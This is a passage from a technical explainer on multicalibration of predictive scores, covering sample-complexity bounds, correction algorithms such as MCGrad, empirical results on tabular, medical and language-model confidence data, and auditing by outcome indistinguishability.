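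### The effect on accuracy

Equalising error rates in the two-score example raised the number of errors from 400 to about 536. Multicalibration requires no comparable loss of accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any class of predictors, such as all small neural networks, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities is less than $6\alpha$ above that of the best predictor in the class.

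The proof adds some groups to the collection. Let $h$ be the best predictor in the class. For each score $v$, the people to whom $h$ gives that score become a group. Now consider the people who score $v$ under $h$ and $u$ under the multicalibrated predictor $f$. If $f$ is exactly calibrated in the new groups, their average true probability is $u$, and changing their score from $v$ to $u$ reduces their mean squared distance by exactly $(v-u)^2$. Averaging over everyone gives

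$$\mathbb{E}[(h-p^*)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(f-p^*)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(f-h)^2].$$

So the more $f$ differs from $h$, the more accurate $f$ is compared with $h$. In the clinic, replacing a score of 0.4 for everyone with the correct scores changes the scores by a mean square of 0.04 and reduces the distance by 0.04. When calibration is only approximate, the improvement may be smaller by up to $4\alpha+\lambda$. This is $5\alpha$ when $\lambda=\alpha$, and sets too small to check add another $\alpha$, which gives the $6\alpha$.

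The $6\alpha$ guarantee is numerically weak. Giving everyone a score of 1/2 never produces a distance of more than 0.25, so a tolerance of 0.1, which allows an extra 0.6, guarantees nothing useful. A builder gets a better assurance by starting the algorithm from $h$. If the estimates are good enough, every correction then brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, and only the final rounding can move them away.

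With limited data, however, corrections can fit noise. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) studies a general version of the algorithm and finds a trade-off between reducing errors in groups and keeping the overall error low, which it controls mainly by stopping early. The paper also finds that, for squared error, an algorithm left to run indefinitely would converge to the closest approximation to $p^*$ that it can reach by adding up the available corrections. Different search methods offer different corrections, so the choice of method affects the final predictor as well as the speed of training.

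### The danger of reusing the same outcomes

Estimating many averages from one sample is safe if the builder lists them in advance. For multiaccuracy, the groups are fixed, and a sample on the order of $\log|\mathcal{C}|/(\alpha^2\gamma)$ is enough to estimate all the averages accurately at once. The multicalibration algorithm also tests sets such as "men who still score 0.4", which depend on its earlier corrections and therefore on the outcomes in the same sample.

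Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers, each of whom was as likely to repay as not, and 100 groups that each contain a random half of them. By chance, the repayment rate in a typical group is a couple of percentage points away from 50%. For each group, the lender notes whether members or non-members repaid at a higher rate, then selects the borrowers who were on the higher-repaying side more than half the time. About 60% of the selected borrowers repaid, but only 50% of new borrowers selected by the same rule will. Combining the small gaps, each harmless on its own, produced a ten-point gap that exists only in this sample.

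The simplest remedy is to collect new outcomes for every correction, which multiplies the amount of data needed by the number of corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues need less data because they use differential privacy. A procedure is differentially private if its output hardly changes when one person's record changes. Its answers therefore depend very little on the peculiarities of a particular sample, and sets chosen using those answers are unlikely to fit those peculiarities.

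In their version, the algorithm submits its current average score for a set as a guess. If the guess is close to the average outcome, the algorithm is told only that it is close enough. Otherwise it receives an estimate of the average outcome with some noise added. The algorithm may make a vast number of checks, but only the second kind of reply leads to a correction, and the earlier proof limits the number of corrections. This method needs about $1/\sqrt{\alpha\beta}$ times as much data as a list of sets fixed in advance, where $\beta$ is the smallest share of the population in any tested set. With the settings used above, that is about 300 times as much, ignoring constants, while using fresh samples could require hundreds of thousands of times as much.

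Ye and Li's algorithm uses a simpler precaution. It searches for errors to correct in one part of the data, then measures those errors on a second part, the validation set. It corrects the largest error measured there, or stops if that error is within the tolerance. Using separate data prevents a correction from seeming useful only because the search fitted it to the people it was measured on. But the algorithm uses the validation set to choose every correction, so the builder should keep a third set for the final test.

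### Finding the group to correct

The algorithm as written tests every group in turn. With 100 yes/no features, the values of four features define about 63 million groups, which a computer can manage. Using five features instead multiplies that number by 38. For large collections of groups, the builder needs a way to find a badly scored group without listing them all.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turn this search into a standard learning problem. In each score bin, each person's label is their outcome minus their score. If the scores are too low for some group, its members' labels are positive on average, so group membership is correlated with the labels. A weak agnostic learner is a procedure that finds a rule correlated with the labels whenever some rule in a given class is. It is "agnostic" because no rule has to fit the labels perfectly, and "weak" because the rule it finds may be much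 less correlated with them than the best one.

The rule can define a group outside the collection. At the start of the clinic example, sick patients have a label of 0.6 and healthy ones a label of −0.4. A rule has the value 1 for people it includes and −1 for everyone else, and its correlation is the average product of this value and the label. The group of older men has a correlation of 0.1. A learner might instead return the rule "older man or younger woman", which has a correlation of 0.2 but isn't in the collection. Adding 0.2 to the scores of the people it includes and subtracting 0.2 from the rest makes every score correct in one step instead of four. More generally, a rule with correlation $\tau$ allows a correction that reduces the mean squared distance by at least $\tau^2$, so the algorithm still stops.

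A builder can use ordinary software for this step, for example by fitting small decision trees to the labels, as MCGrad does. But the software may find nothing because it missed a group, so the builder can claim multicalibration for the whole collection only if the learner reliably finds a correlated rule when one exists.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that anyone who can train multicalibrated predictors efficiently can build an efficient weak agnostic learner. Given a set of labels between −1 and 1, they train a multicalibrated predictor of the labels and use the sign of its prediction as the rule. If some group in the collection is correlated with the labels, the predictions can't all be close to zero, because they would then be wrong within that group. Since the predictions are calibrated, people with positive predictions have positive labels on average, and likewise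 for negative ones. For example, with a tolerance of 0.005 and groups of at least 5% of the population, a correlation of 0.2 between some group in the collection and the labels guarantees a rule with a correlation of at least 0.03.

Because of this equivalence, no method can avoid the search problem in general. Agnostic learning is hard for many classes, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, some collections require time that grows as a power of the number of groups. With billions of billions of groups, training can take too long to be practical even when there is enough data.

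The result is about the worst case. If the true probabilities follow a pattern that is easy to learn, the builder can learn them directly and skip the search. Requiring calibration on a collection that no feasible algorithm can search also goes beyond what multicalibration was meant to require.

### How much data it takes

The first guarantee, from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, required a number of outcomes of the order of

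$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

Later papers mostly measure error differently. For each group, they add up the errors at all the scores, weighted by the share of the population involved, and then take the worst group:

$$\max_{S\in\mathcal{C}}\ \sum_v\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{x\in S,\ f(x)=v\}\,(v-y)\bigr]\Bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

Because this measure weights errors by group size, a small group's average error can be much larger than $\varepsilon$. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) converts the original guarantee to this measure and finds that about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ outcomes are enough. Better algorithms reduced this number to $\varepsilon^{-4}$ by 2022 and later to $\varepsilon^{-3}$. The paper proves that $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is also necessary, up to logarithmic factors.

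| Requirement | Growth | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration overall, or in a small fixed number of groups | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration for many groups, best possible | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Multicalibration, original guarantee | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ | 10 million | 100 trillion |

The numbers leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how fast the number of records needed grows, not how many a project should collect. Plain calibration needs few records because a builder can estimate the overall average and give it to everyone. With a few groups, the builder can estimate a separate average for each combination of groups, as the clinic could with its four quarters. The number of combinations doubles with each extra group, so this soon becomes impractical.

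The lower bound uses a population with about $1/\varepsilon$ types of people, whose outcome rates rise gradually from one type to the next. A fairly small collection of groups is enough to prevent the predictor from lumping different types together. It therefore has to estimate about $1/\varepsilon$ rates, each to within about $\varepsilon$, and each estimate takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ outcomes, for a total of about $\varepsilon^{-3}$. The example has a single feature and rates that only go up, so the difficulty doesn't depend on unusual data. But it is a worst case, and a builder whose groups overlap in less demanding ways may need fewer outcomes.

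The number of outcomes needed grows faster when the builder predicts something more complicated than an average. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) proves a lower bound of about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$, under certain conditions, for what it calls $k$-level properties. With $k=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is about 100 million outcomes, compared with 1 million for an average.

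### One person, one score

The first algorithms to reach $\varepsilon^{-3}$ produced randomised predictors, which draw a new score each time somebody asks for one. Two applicants with identical files could get different scores, and so could one applicant who applied twice. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, object that this makes a predictor harder to audit and is hard to reconcile with the idea that its scores are trustworthy.

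Drawing each person's score once and keeping it works if no two people have the same file, because nobody could then tell whether the draw took place in advance. It can fail when files repeat. In Noarov and Roth's example, half of the population has one file and always has outcome 0, while the other half has another file and always has outcome 1. The predictor gives people with the first file a score of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. It gives people with the second file a score of 1/3 one-third of the time and 2/3 otherwise. A third of the people who score 1/3 have outcome 1, as do two-thirds of those who score 2/3, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. But permanently choosing one of the two scores for each file leaves a calibration error of at least 1/6.

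Here the builder could easily estimate the rate for each file, since both are common. The difficult files are those that appear too often to ignore but not often enough to estimate well. Noarov and Roth's algorithm calculates a range of plausible rates for each file, which is narrow for common files and wide for rare ones. It allows the random scores to vary only near that range, and then fixes them. The resulting predictor always gives the same file the same score, and it requires about

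$$\frac{1/\varepsilon+\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

outcomes. The best earlier guarantee for a predictor without randomness was about $\varepsilon^{-6}$. The formula also shows how little extra groups cost in data. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, going from a thousand groups to a million raises the requirement by only about 6%.

### The price of not listing the groups

Noarov and Roth's algorithm keeps a weight for every group, which is impossible when the collection of groups is very rich. Okoroafor asks how much data a builder needs if they can access the collection only through a learning oracle, a routine that takes weighted examples and returns the group that fits them best. This oracle is stronger than a weak agnostic learner, which may return a much worse rule.

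The number of outcomes needed depends on the collection's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of people whom its groups can divide in every possible way. An algorithm that can list the groups needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}+d\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ outcomes. Okoroafor's algorithm, which uses the oracle, needs about $d\,\varepsilon^{-3}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d=100$, that is roughly 11,000 outcomes for the first algorithm and 100,000 for the second, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Earlier algorithms that used an oracle needed $\varepsilon^{-7}$ or more.

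Okoroafor proves that the overhead is unavoidable when $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$ and the algorithm makes a reasonable number of calls to the oracle. The proof hides a few informative groups among a huge number of random ones. For any query the algorithm makes, some random group fits at least as well as the informative ones, so the oracle returns that group and the algorithm gains no information. The algorithm then has to learn from outcomes what it could have learned from the informative groups.

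This construction is artificial. A builder who uses small decision trees can see how the groups are defined and may be able to use that, so they may not need the extra data. Computing time may be a greater obstacle than data. The guarantee allows about $d\,\varepsilon^{-6}$ calls to the oracle, or 100 million in the same example, and each call is a training run.

### Predictions made in sequence

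A lender may also score applicants one after another and adjust the predictor as borrowers repay or default. Online multicalibration handles this case without assumptions about how outcomes arise, so the guarantee holds even if the economy changes or an adversary chooses the outcomes. The errors at each score add up over $T$ predictions, and the best algorithms keep the total in the worst group to about $T^{2/3}$.

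This number comes from balancing two sources of error for a hypothetical forecaster who knows every true probability and rounds it to one of $m$ values. Rounding adds a total error of up to $T/m$. Chance adds about $\sqrt{mT}$, because the outcomes at each of the $m$ values differ from their expected total by about $\sqrt{T/m}$. With a million predictions and 100 values, both errors are about 10,000, or 0.01 per prediction. More values would increase the error from chance, and fewer would increase the error from rounding.

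For plain calibration, a forecaster can do very slightly better with biased forecasts whose errors cancel out than with unbiased ones. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that this is impossible in general for multicalibration. Its first proof uses only three groups: forecasts well above the true probability, forecasts well below it, and forecasts close to it. A forecaster who is often biased builds up error in one of the first two groups, and an unbiased one builds up chance error in the third, so no algorithm can guarantee a total error much below $T^{2/3}$.

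These groups depend on the forecast itself, unlike a group such as older men. For groups defined only by features, the paper proves nearly the same bound using a collection of groups that grows slowly with $T$. If the number of groups is fixed, the lender can run a separate forecaster for each combination of groups, which makes multicalibration harder than plain calibration by at most a constant factor. In general, an average error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ predictions without assuming that the future resembles the past, the same as the number of outcomes needed in a fixed sample.

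### Training as a game

*A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) showed that many of these algorithms are different ways to play one game. One player proposes a predictor, and the other names a group and score bin where the predictor is wrong, and the direction of the error. Each player can either make the best reply to the opponent's move or follow a no-regret rule, which over many rounds does nearly as well as the best single move would have. If the first player follows a no-regret rule and the second always names the worst error, the result is a correction algorithm like the original one, and it produces a deterministic predictor. If both follow no-regret rules, training takes less data but produces a random mixture of predictors. For predictions made in sequence, the first player makes the best reply and the second follows a no-regret rule.

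The choice of update rule affects the results. Haghtalab and colleagues trained predictors of income on about 24,000 census records with roughly 130 groups and tested them on another 6,000. After 50 rounds, additive updates like those of the original algorithm left a multicalibration error of 0.083 on the test records. Replacing them with Hedge, a rule that multiplies weights instead of adding to them, reduced the error to 0.064, and using a variant of Hedge for both players reduced it to 0.027. Three of the methods that always corrected the worst error had no measurable error on the training records but errors of 0.047 to 0.064 on the test records. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that using the variant for both players may reduce such overfitting because it chooses groups more gradually.

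## Deciding whether a separate correction step is worth it

A correction step needs outcomes that were not used in training. A neural network often fits its training records so closely that its scores look calibrated there in every group, and an algorithm that searches the same records finds nothing to correct. The builder therefore has to hold back records that could have improved the predictor. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran the first broad test of whether doing so is worthwhile. The answer depends partly on how one measures the error.

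### Measuring the error on a finite sample

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between the mean score $\bar f_b$ in a bin and the share $\bar y_b$ of people there who have outcome 1, weighted by the number of people $n_b$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar f_b-\bar y_b\bigr|.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) can depend heavily on where the bins begin and end. Suppose 1,000 people score 0.499 and 40% of them have outcome 1, while another 1,000 score 0.501 and 60% have outcome 1. A bin edge at 0.5 separates the two groups, and ECE is about 0.1. If every score rose by 0.002, all 2,000 people would be in one bin, the errors would nearly cancel out, and ECE would be 0.002.

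Smoothed ECE (smECE) averages errors over neighbouring scores instead of using bins, so it is close to zero in both cases. Hansen and colleagues recommend it, and found that the choice of measure matters on small datasets. When they trained decision trees on MEPS, a survey of medical spending with about 11,000 records, one of the corrections reduced the error in the worst group from 0.261 to 0.156 by ECE, but only from 0.166 to 0.155 by smECE. On datasets with more than 100,000 records, the two measures nearly always led to the same choice of model.

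To measure multicalibration, Hansen and colleagues compute the calibration error in every group and report the largest. This prevents a large group's good results from obscuring a small group's bad ones, but the largest error is the most likely to be partly due to chance. Even if perfectly calibrated scores are spread evenly over ten bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) in a group of 100 people averages about 0.1, because each bin contains only ten outcomes.

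The next table shows how the same gap can be noise in one group and a finding in another. Everyone in both groups has a score of about 0.3 for some disease.

| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 10,000 |
| Members with the disease | 35 | 3,500 |
| Gap between outcomes and scores | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of the gap if the scores are right | 0.046 | 0.0046 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 1.1 | 10.9 |

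If the scores are correct, chance produces a gap of at least 0.05 about a third of the time in the small group and almost never in the large one. An evaluator who checked 20 separate groups of 100 people would typically find a largest gap of about 0.1, even with correct scores.

Tax and colleagues use a measure that needs neither bins nor smoothing, the estimated cumulative calibration error (ECCE). The evaluator lists people in order of their scores and looks for the stretch of the list where outcomes and scores differ most in total:

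$$\text{ECCE}=\frac{1}{n}\max_{i\le j}\Bigl|\sum_{k=i}^{j}(y_k-f_k)\Bigr|.$$

Dividing this measure by its noise level, $\sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_k f_k(1-f_k)}$, shows how strong the evidence of miscalibration is. For a calibrated predictor, the ratio averages about 1.6 rather than zero in large samples, because the evaluator picks the worst stretch of predictions. The multicalibration error (MCE) is the largest of these ratios across all groups.

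In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure and found that without the division by $\sigma$ the results are mostly noise. They multiply the largest ratio by the noise level of the whole population, which turns it back into an error between 0 and 1. A group with 1% of the population and similar scores has a noise level ten times as high, so an error of 0.2 in that group counts as 0.02. This is a reasonable guard against false alarms, but like other measures weighted by group size, it can hide a serious error in a small minority. A builder should therefore also report each group's plain gap and its uncertainty.

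### How far ordinary training gets

Ordinary training chooses, from some class of predictors, the one with the smallest average error on the training records. This alone might produce multicalibration, because each correction in the 2018 algorithm lowers the squared error. A network flexible enough to include such a correction therefore cannot reach its smallest possible error without making it.

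*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a network that minimises the error perfectly is multicalibrated for groups that some smaller network can define. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) point out in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that the theorem doesn't specify how much smaller that network must be. Real training also stops short of the minimum. A network whose mean squared error is within 0.0005 of the minimum can still be off by 0.1 on average for 5% of the population, because correcting that gap would lower the error by only $0.05\times0.1^2=0.0005$.

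In a simulated example from Ye and Li, random forests often had a lower overall error than a linear model but a larger average error within groups. A linear model with an indicator for each group must match each group's average outcome exactly on its training data, but a forest does not have to. When Ye and Li removed the group indicators, the linear model's errors within groups grew too.

Hansen and colleagues tested how much of this matters in practice on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They ran correction algorithms more than 45,000 times, varying the settings and the share of records held back. They compared the results with ordinary training on all the records and with simple recalibration, which ignores groups. One such recalibration method, isotonic regression, replaces scores with observed rates without reversing the order of any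 two scores.

The table gives the worst-group smECE on MEPS. For each correction algorithm, it uses the settings that did best on validation data.

| Base model | No correction | 2018 algorithm | Game-based algorithms | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
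| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

The first three models were already well calibrated overall, and no correction clearly improved them. The other three were not, and the 2018 algorithm improved all of them. Isotonic regression achieved most of the same improvement for naive Bayes but none of it for the other two. On three other tabular datasets, corrections lowered the worst-group error of the well-calibrated models by at most 0.01. The exception was HMDA, a set of mortgage applications, where they lowered it by 0.03 to 0.05. For neural networks on HMDA, achieving the lowest worst-group error reduced accuracy by about 2%.

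The 2018 algorithm's score is 0.104 in every row, which suggests that the selected version did not use the base model. Its accuracy was 83.5% in every case, close to the 83% or so that predicting 0 for everyone would achieve, since only about 17% of the people in MEPS have outcome 1. The neural network's accuracy was 86.4%. A builder who looked only at the worst group's calibration could choose a predictor that is much worse at distinguishing between people.

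Corrections helped more on text and images. The 2018 algorithm lowered the worst-group error in five of six experiments. The largest reduction was from 0.07 to 0.02, for a network that detects tumours in tissue images. The smallest was from 0.06 to 0.043, for a language model that classifies online comments. Isotonic regression did better on that model, at 0.032, and improved the worst group in four of the six experiments.

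The newer game-based algorithms of Haghtalab and colleagues have better theoretical guarantees, but Hansen and colleagues did not find them better in practice. The 2018 algorithm performed better in 17 of the 24 tabular experiments that showed a clear difference. The newer algorithms were less sensitive to their settings, which helps because finding good settings could take one or two hours for each predictor.

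Later studies partly support this. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) corrects a predictor by adding many small decision trees and rounds the scores into bins only at the end. Ordinary training left little to correct on one dataset, but on the others the uncorrected predictor had a higher error than the corrected ones, and the paper concludes that correction is necessary in general. In Futami and Ishida's tests, Platt scaling calibrated scores less reliably for the worst combination of group and score bin than it did overall.

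### MCGrad and its results at Meta

MCGrad, Tax and colleagues' tree-based method, uses gradient boosting, which fits a long series of small decision trees, each to the errors that the earlier ones left. The trees receive the current score as an extra feature. A tree can therefore pick out men over 50 whose score is below 0.5, which is a group within a range of scores, the same kind of set that the 2018 algorithm corrects. The method works as follows:

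1. Split the records into a training part and a validation part.
2. Fit a series of trees to the training outcomes, using the features and the current scores, and add the result to the scores. The addition uses log-odds, so the scores stay between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the new log-odds by one constant, usually close to 1, because boosting makes deliberately small corrections.
4. Measure the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, on the validation part. If it fell, return to step 2 with the new scores. Otherwise discard the last round.
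5. Refit the chosen number of rounds on all the records.

If even the first round doesn't help, the builder keeps the original scores. Several rounds are usually necessary because a correction moves people to new scores, where new errors can appear. On six of the 11 public datasets that Tax and colleagues used, the MCE more than doubled when they stopped after one round.

As another safeguard, the sum of $f(1-f)$ over each set of people that a tree treats alike must be at least 20, which takes 80 people with a score of 0.5 but about 2,000 with a score of 0.01. Without this minimum, the trees could group a few low scorers who all happened to have outcome 0 and push their scores almost to zero.

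Globus-Harris and Livni Navon explain when methods of this type work in theory. If the trees can shift the scores of a whole group, the result is multiaccuracy. If they can also confine the shift to a range of scores, the result is multicalibration, provided the final scores are rounded into bins. The data requirement remains even without bins during training, because trees that can express more corrections need more records to fit reliably.

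The 11 public datasets have between 11,000 and 3.2 million records. The base predictor was always logistic regression. Tax and colleagues measured MCE for a short list of groups (fewer than 15 per dataset) and for a very large number of groups generated from the features.

| Method | Average reduction in MCE, generated groups | Average reduction in MCE, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
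| Discretization-free method | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| 2018 algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 datasets for the generated groups but on only 5 for the listed ones. For a builder who can name the groups, the discretization-free method does almost as well on average. MCGrad presumably leads on the generated groups partly because the discretization-free method and the 2018 algorithm correct only for groups that somebody lists. MCGrad is also much faster when there are many groups. With 1,000, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 1,300 for the discretization-free method and 5,000 for the 2018 algorithm.

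MCGrad also reduced log loss by 10.4% on average. But logistic regression misses many patterns that boosted trees can find, so a builder might have gotten much of this improvement by training boosted trees instead. The public tests don't include that comparison.

Meta's live tests are more informative on this point because the existing models were already boosted trees with Platt scaling. For 24 of 27 models, the version with MCGrad did significantly better on the model's chosen measure, and Meta deployed it. PRAUC, which measures how well scores pick out people with outcome 1, rose for 24 models and stayed about the same for the other three.

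Tax and colleagues also compared test results with and without MCGrad for 120 models on a second platform, and later for 65.

| | 120 models | 65 models |
|---|---|---|
| Models with better log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Models with better PRAUC | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Models with better ECE | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in ECE | −54% | −58% |
| Change in ECE, worst tenth of models | +8% or more | +26% or more |
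| Change in PRAUC, worst tenth of models | −2% or more | −5% or more |

Most models that did not improve stayed about the same, but some clearly got worse. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of those that got worse and mostly found mistakes by the engineers, such as using training and test records from different populations. Validation cannot prevent this harm because it protects only against errors that show up in the validation records. A real change in the population after deployment could have the same effect.

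Meta employs most of the team and has an interest in the method's success. The production results mostly cover overall performance and don't include the error for the group with the least accurate predictions. They are therefore good evidence that this kind of correction can improve a commercial model, but weak evidence that it makes the model fairer.

### Corrections to medical risk scores

Medical studies measure errors within groups more directly. *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) adapted the 2018 algorithm to two widely used risk scores. It tested the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate cardiovascular disease risk, on 1,021,041 patients, and FRAX, which estimates fracture risk, on 1,116,324. The groups were combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

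Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for many groups. Barda and colleagues compared each group's average prediction with its average outcome. The correction reduced the variance of this measure across groups by 98.8% for cardiovascular risk and 94.3% for fractures, so the standard deviation fell by about 89% and 76%.

These are large improvements on very large samples, but the measure concerns group averages, so on its own it establishes something closer to multiaccuracy than to multicalibration. According to a review, *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, the study included only groups of at least 5,000 people and tested the correction on records that were not used to fit it but came from the same health organisation. *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda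 and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the benefit of a similar correction remained when the population changed.

A correction can also be useful when a builder has no individual outcomes. In early 2020, the Israeli health organisation Clalit needed to estimate its members' risk of dying from COVID-19 before it had enough patients to learn from. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (Barda, Riesel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Clalit trained a predictor of severe respiratory infection and sepsis on members' earlier records. The predictor's scores were much too low for COVID-19 deaths, especially among older people, and a multicalibration algorithm then adjusted them to match published COVID-19 death rates by age and sex.

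Clalit later tested the result on 4,179 patients, of whom 143 died. The corrected scores were much better calibrated than the original ones. Flagging everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5% picked out 15% of the patients, including 88% of those who died. The US Centers for Disease Control's list of risk factors picked out 40% of the patients, including 98% of those who died. Clalit used the scores to decide which members to warn by phone and, along with other criteria, whom to test first.

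This is a good example of a correction changing real decisions, but it does not show that the scores were calibrated within small groups, which would be hard to check with 143 deaths. Published death rates are group averages, so they can't show whether each score within a group is right.

Simple recalibration is sometimes enough in medicine too. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* tested several adjustments to a model already in use in a New York health system. Logistic recalibration, which resembles Platt scaling, worked best. It improved calibration overall and across patient groups.

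### Confidence scores for language models

Researchers have also applied multicalibration to answers from language models. Here the score is the estimated probability that an answer is correct, and the groups contain questions instead of people. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.8, half of them about geography and half about medicine. If 95% of the geography answers and 65% of the medical answers are right, the confidence is calibrated overall but too high for the medical answers.

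Questions do not come with attributes such as age or sex, so somebody has to create the groups. According to Ye and Li, Detommaso and colleagues did this in 2024 either by clustering texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, or by having a language model annotate the texts. They used the resulting scores to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

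Hansen and colleagues report that they also had trouble with the standard algorithm, which overfits easily, so they stopped it early and let the bins adapt to the data. They wanted to make confidence more reliable overall, not fairer to particular groups of people. A builder could use the same method to check, for example, whether confidence is equally reliable for questions in different dialects, but would first need a way to identify the dialects and enough answers in each that are known to be right or wrong.

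### Why the studies seem to disagree

Hansen and colleagues found that isotonic regression is often competitive with multicalibration algorithms and that a builder may have to give up some accuracy. Tax and colleagues say their results contradict both findings, but the contradiction is smaller than it looks.

The two teams used some of the same datasets, and their results on the smaller ones largely agree. MCGrad reduced MCE by only 2.8% on MEPS and 4% on a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers. Hansen and colleagues also found little to gain on these datasets for models that were already calibrated. Tax and colleagues report a 93% reduction on one dataset, but it contains census records of 3.2 million people, far more than any of Hansen and colleagues' tabular datasets.

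The base models also differ. Hansen and colleagues included neural networks and random forests, which can learn differences between groups during training. Logistic regression on a large dataset leaves many more of these differences for a later step to find. The number of groups matters too, because a model may be calibrated for 15 broad groups and still be miscalibrated for many narrower ones.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the measures. Suppose scores of about 0.3 are too low by 0.005 in a group of a million people. That error is about 11 standard deviations, so MCE is high, and removing the error reduces it by a large percentage. Hansen and colleagues measure the plain gap, which would be only 0.005, and few builders would think that worth correcting. Builders are therefore better off using MCE to find out whether an error is real and the plain gap to decide whether it matters.

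The accuracy results reflect differences between methods. MCGrad keeps a round of corrections only if log loss falls on the validation records, and then refits on all of them. The original 2018 algorithm has no such check, and Hansen and colleagues chose its settings based on the worst group's calibration, even when this reduced accuracy.

### A procedure for the builder

Before changing any scores, a builder should find out why they are wrong. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers for skipping this step. When the Framingham model of heart disease overestimated risk for Japanese American, Hispanic and Native American men, researchers replaced its average risk factors and disease rates with local figures without discussing the cause. If the scores look too high because doctors miss more of a group's cases, a correction would copy that error into the scores. If the recorded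 outcomes are accurate, the studies above support the following steps.

1. Set aside test records that nobody uses for training, correction or the choice of settings. Train a good model on the rest, and measure its error overall and in every group. Report each gap with the group's size and the gap that chance alone would produce.
2. If some gaps are both real and large enough to affect decisions, try isotonic regression or Platt scaling on validation records. These take little time and have few or no settings to choose.
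3. If the gaps remain, hold back part of the training data and run a multicalibration algorithm on it. Try several shares, such as 20% and 40%, and use separate validation records to choose between them.
4. Compare the result with the original model trained on all the available records, not with a weaker version trained on what was left. Check log loss and how well the scores separate people with different outcomes, because accuracy can hide a predictor that gives nearly everyone the same answer.
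5. Use the test records for a final check, and look at the smallest groups individually.

The last check may be inconclusive when a group is very small. In Lett and colleagues' study of emergency admissions, American Indian or Alaska Native men accounted for about 0.1% of visits at one hospital. Correcting for combinations of race, ethnicity and gender brought their average calibration error to 0.097, compared with 0.119 after correcting for each attribute separately. But the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 0.033 to 0.159, which includes 0.119. The builder needs more outcomes before claiming that the group's scores are reliable.

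## Auditing a predictor built by someone else

A court, hospital or regulator often has to judge a predictor that another organisation trained. Like the builder, its auditors can compare scores with outcomes, but they may see only part of the predictor. Dwork and colleagues define a standard that such auditors can demand, called outcome indistinguishability, and show how it changes with the auditors' access to the predictor.

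### Real outcomes and simulated ones

Suppose an auditor receives a patient's file and an outcome. The outcome is either what happened to the patient or a random draw that is 1 with probability equal to the score the predictor gave the patient. The predictor passes if no test in a given class can distinguish the real outcomes from the random draws.

Formally, a test $A$ takes a person's features $x$ and an outcome, and returns 1 or 0. Let $y$ be the real outcome and $\tilde y$ the simulated one. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if every test in the class satisfies

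$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

At the clinic that gave all its patients a score of 0.4, older men make up a quarter of the patients, and 60% of them have the disease. Suppose a test of the predictor returns 1 for an older man with the disease and 0 for anyone else. It returns 1 with probability $0.25\times0.6=0.15$ on real outcomes and $0.25\times0.4=0.10$ on outcomes simulated from the scores. The gap is 0.05, so the predictor fails at any tolerance below 0.05.

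The auditor needs enough patients to detect this gap. With 100 patients from each source, chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With 1,000 from each source, the standard deviation is about 0.015, so a gap of 0.05 is unlikely to be due to chance.

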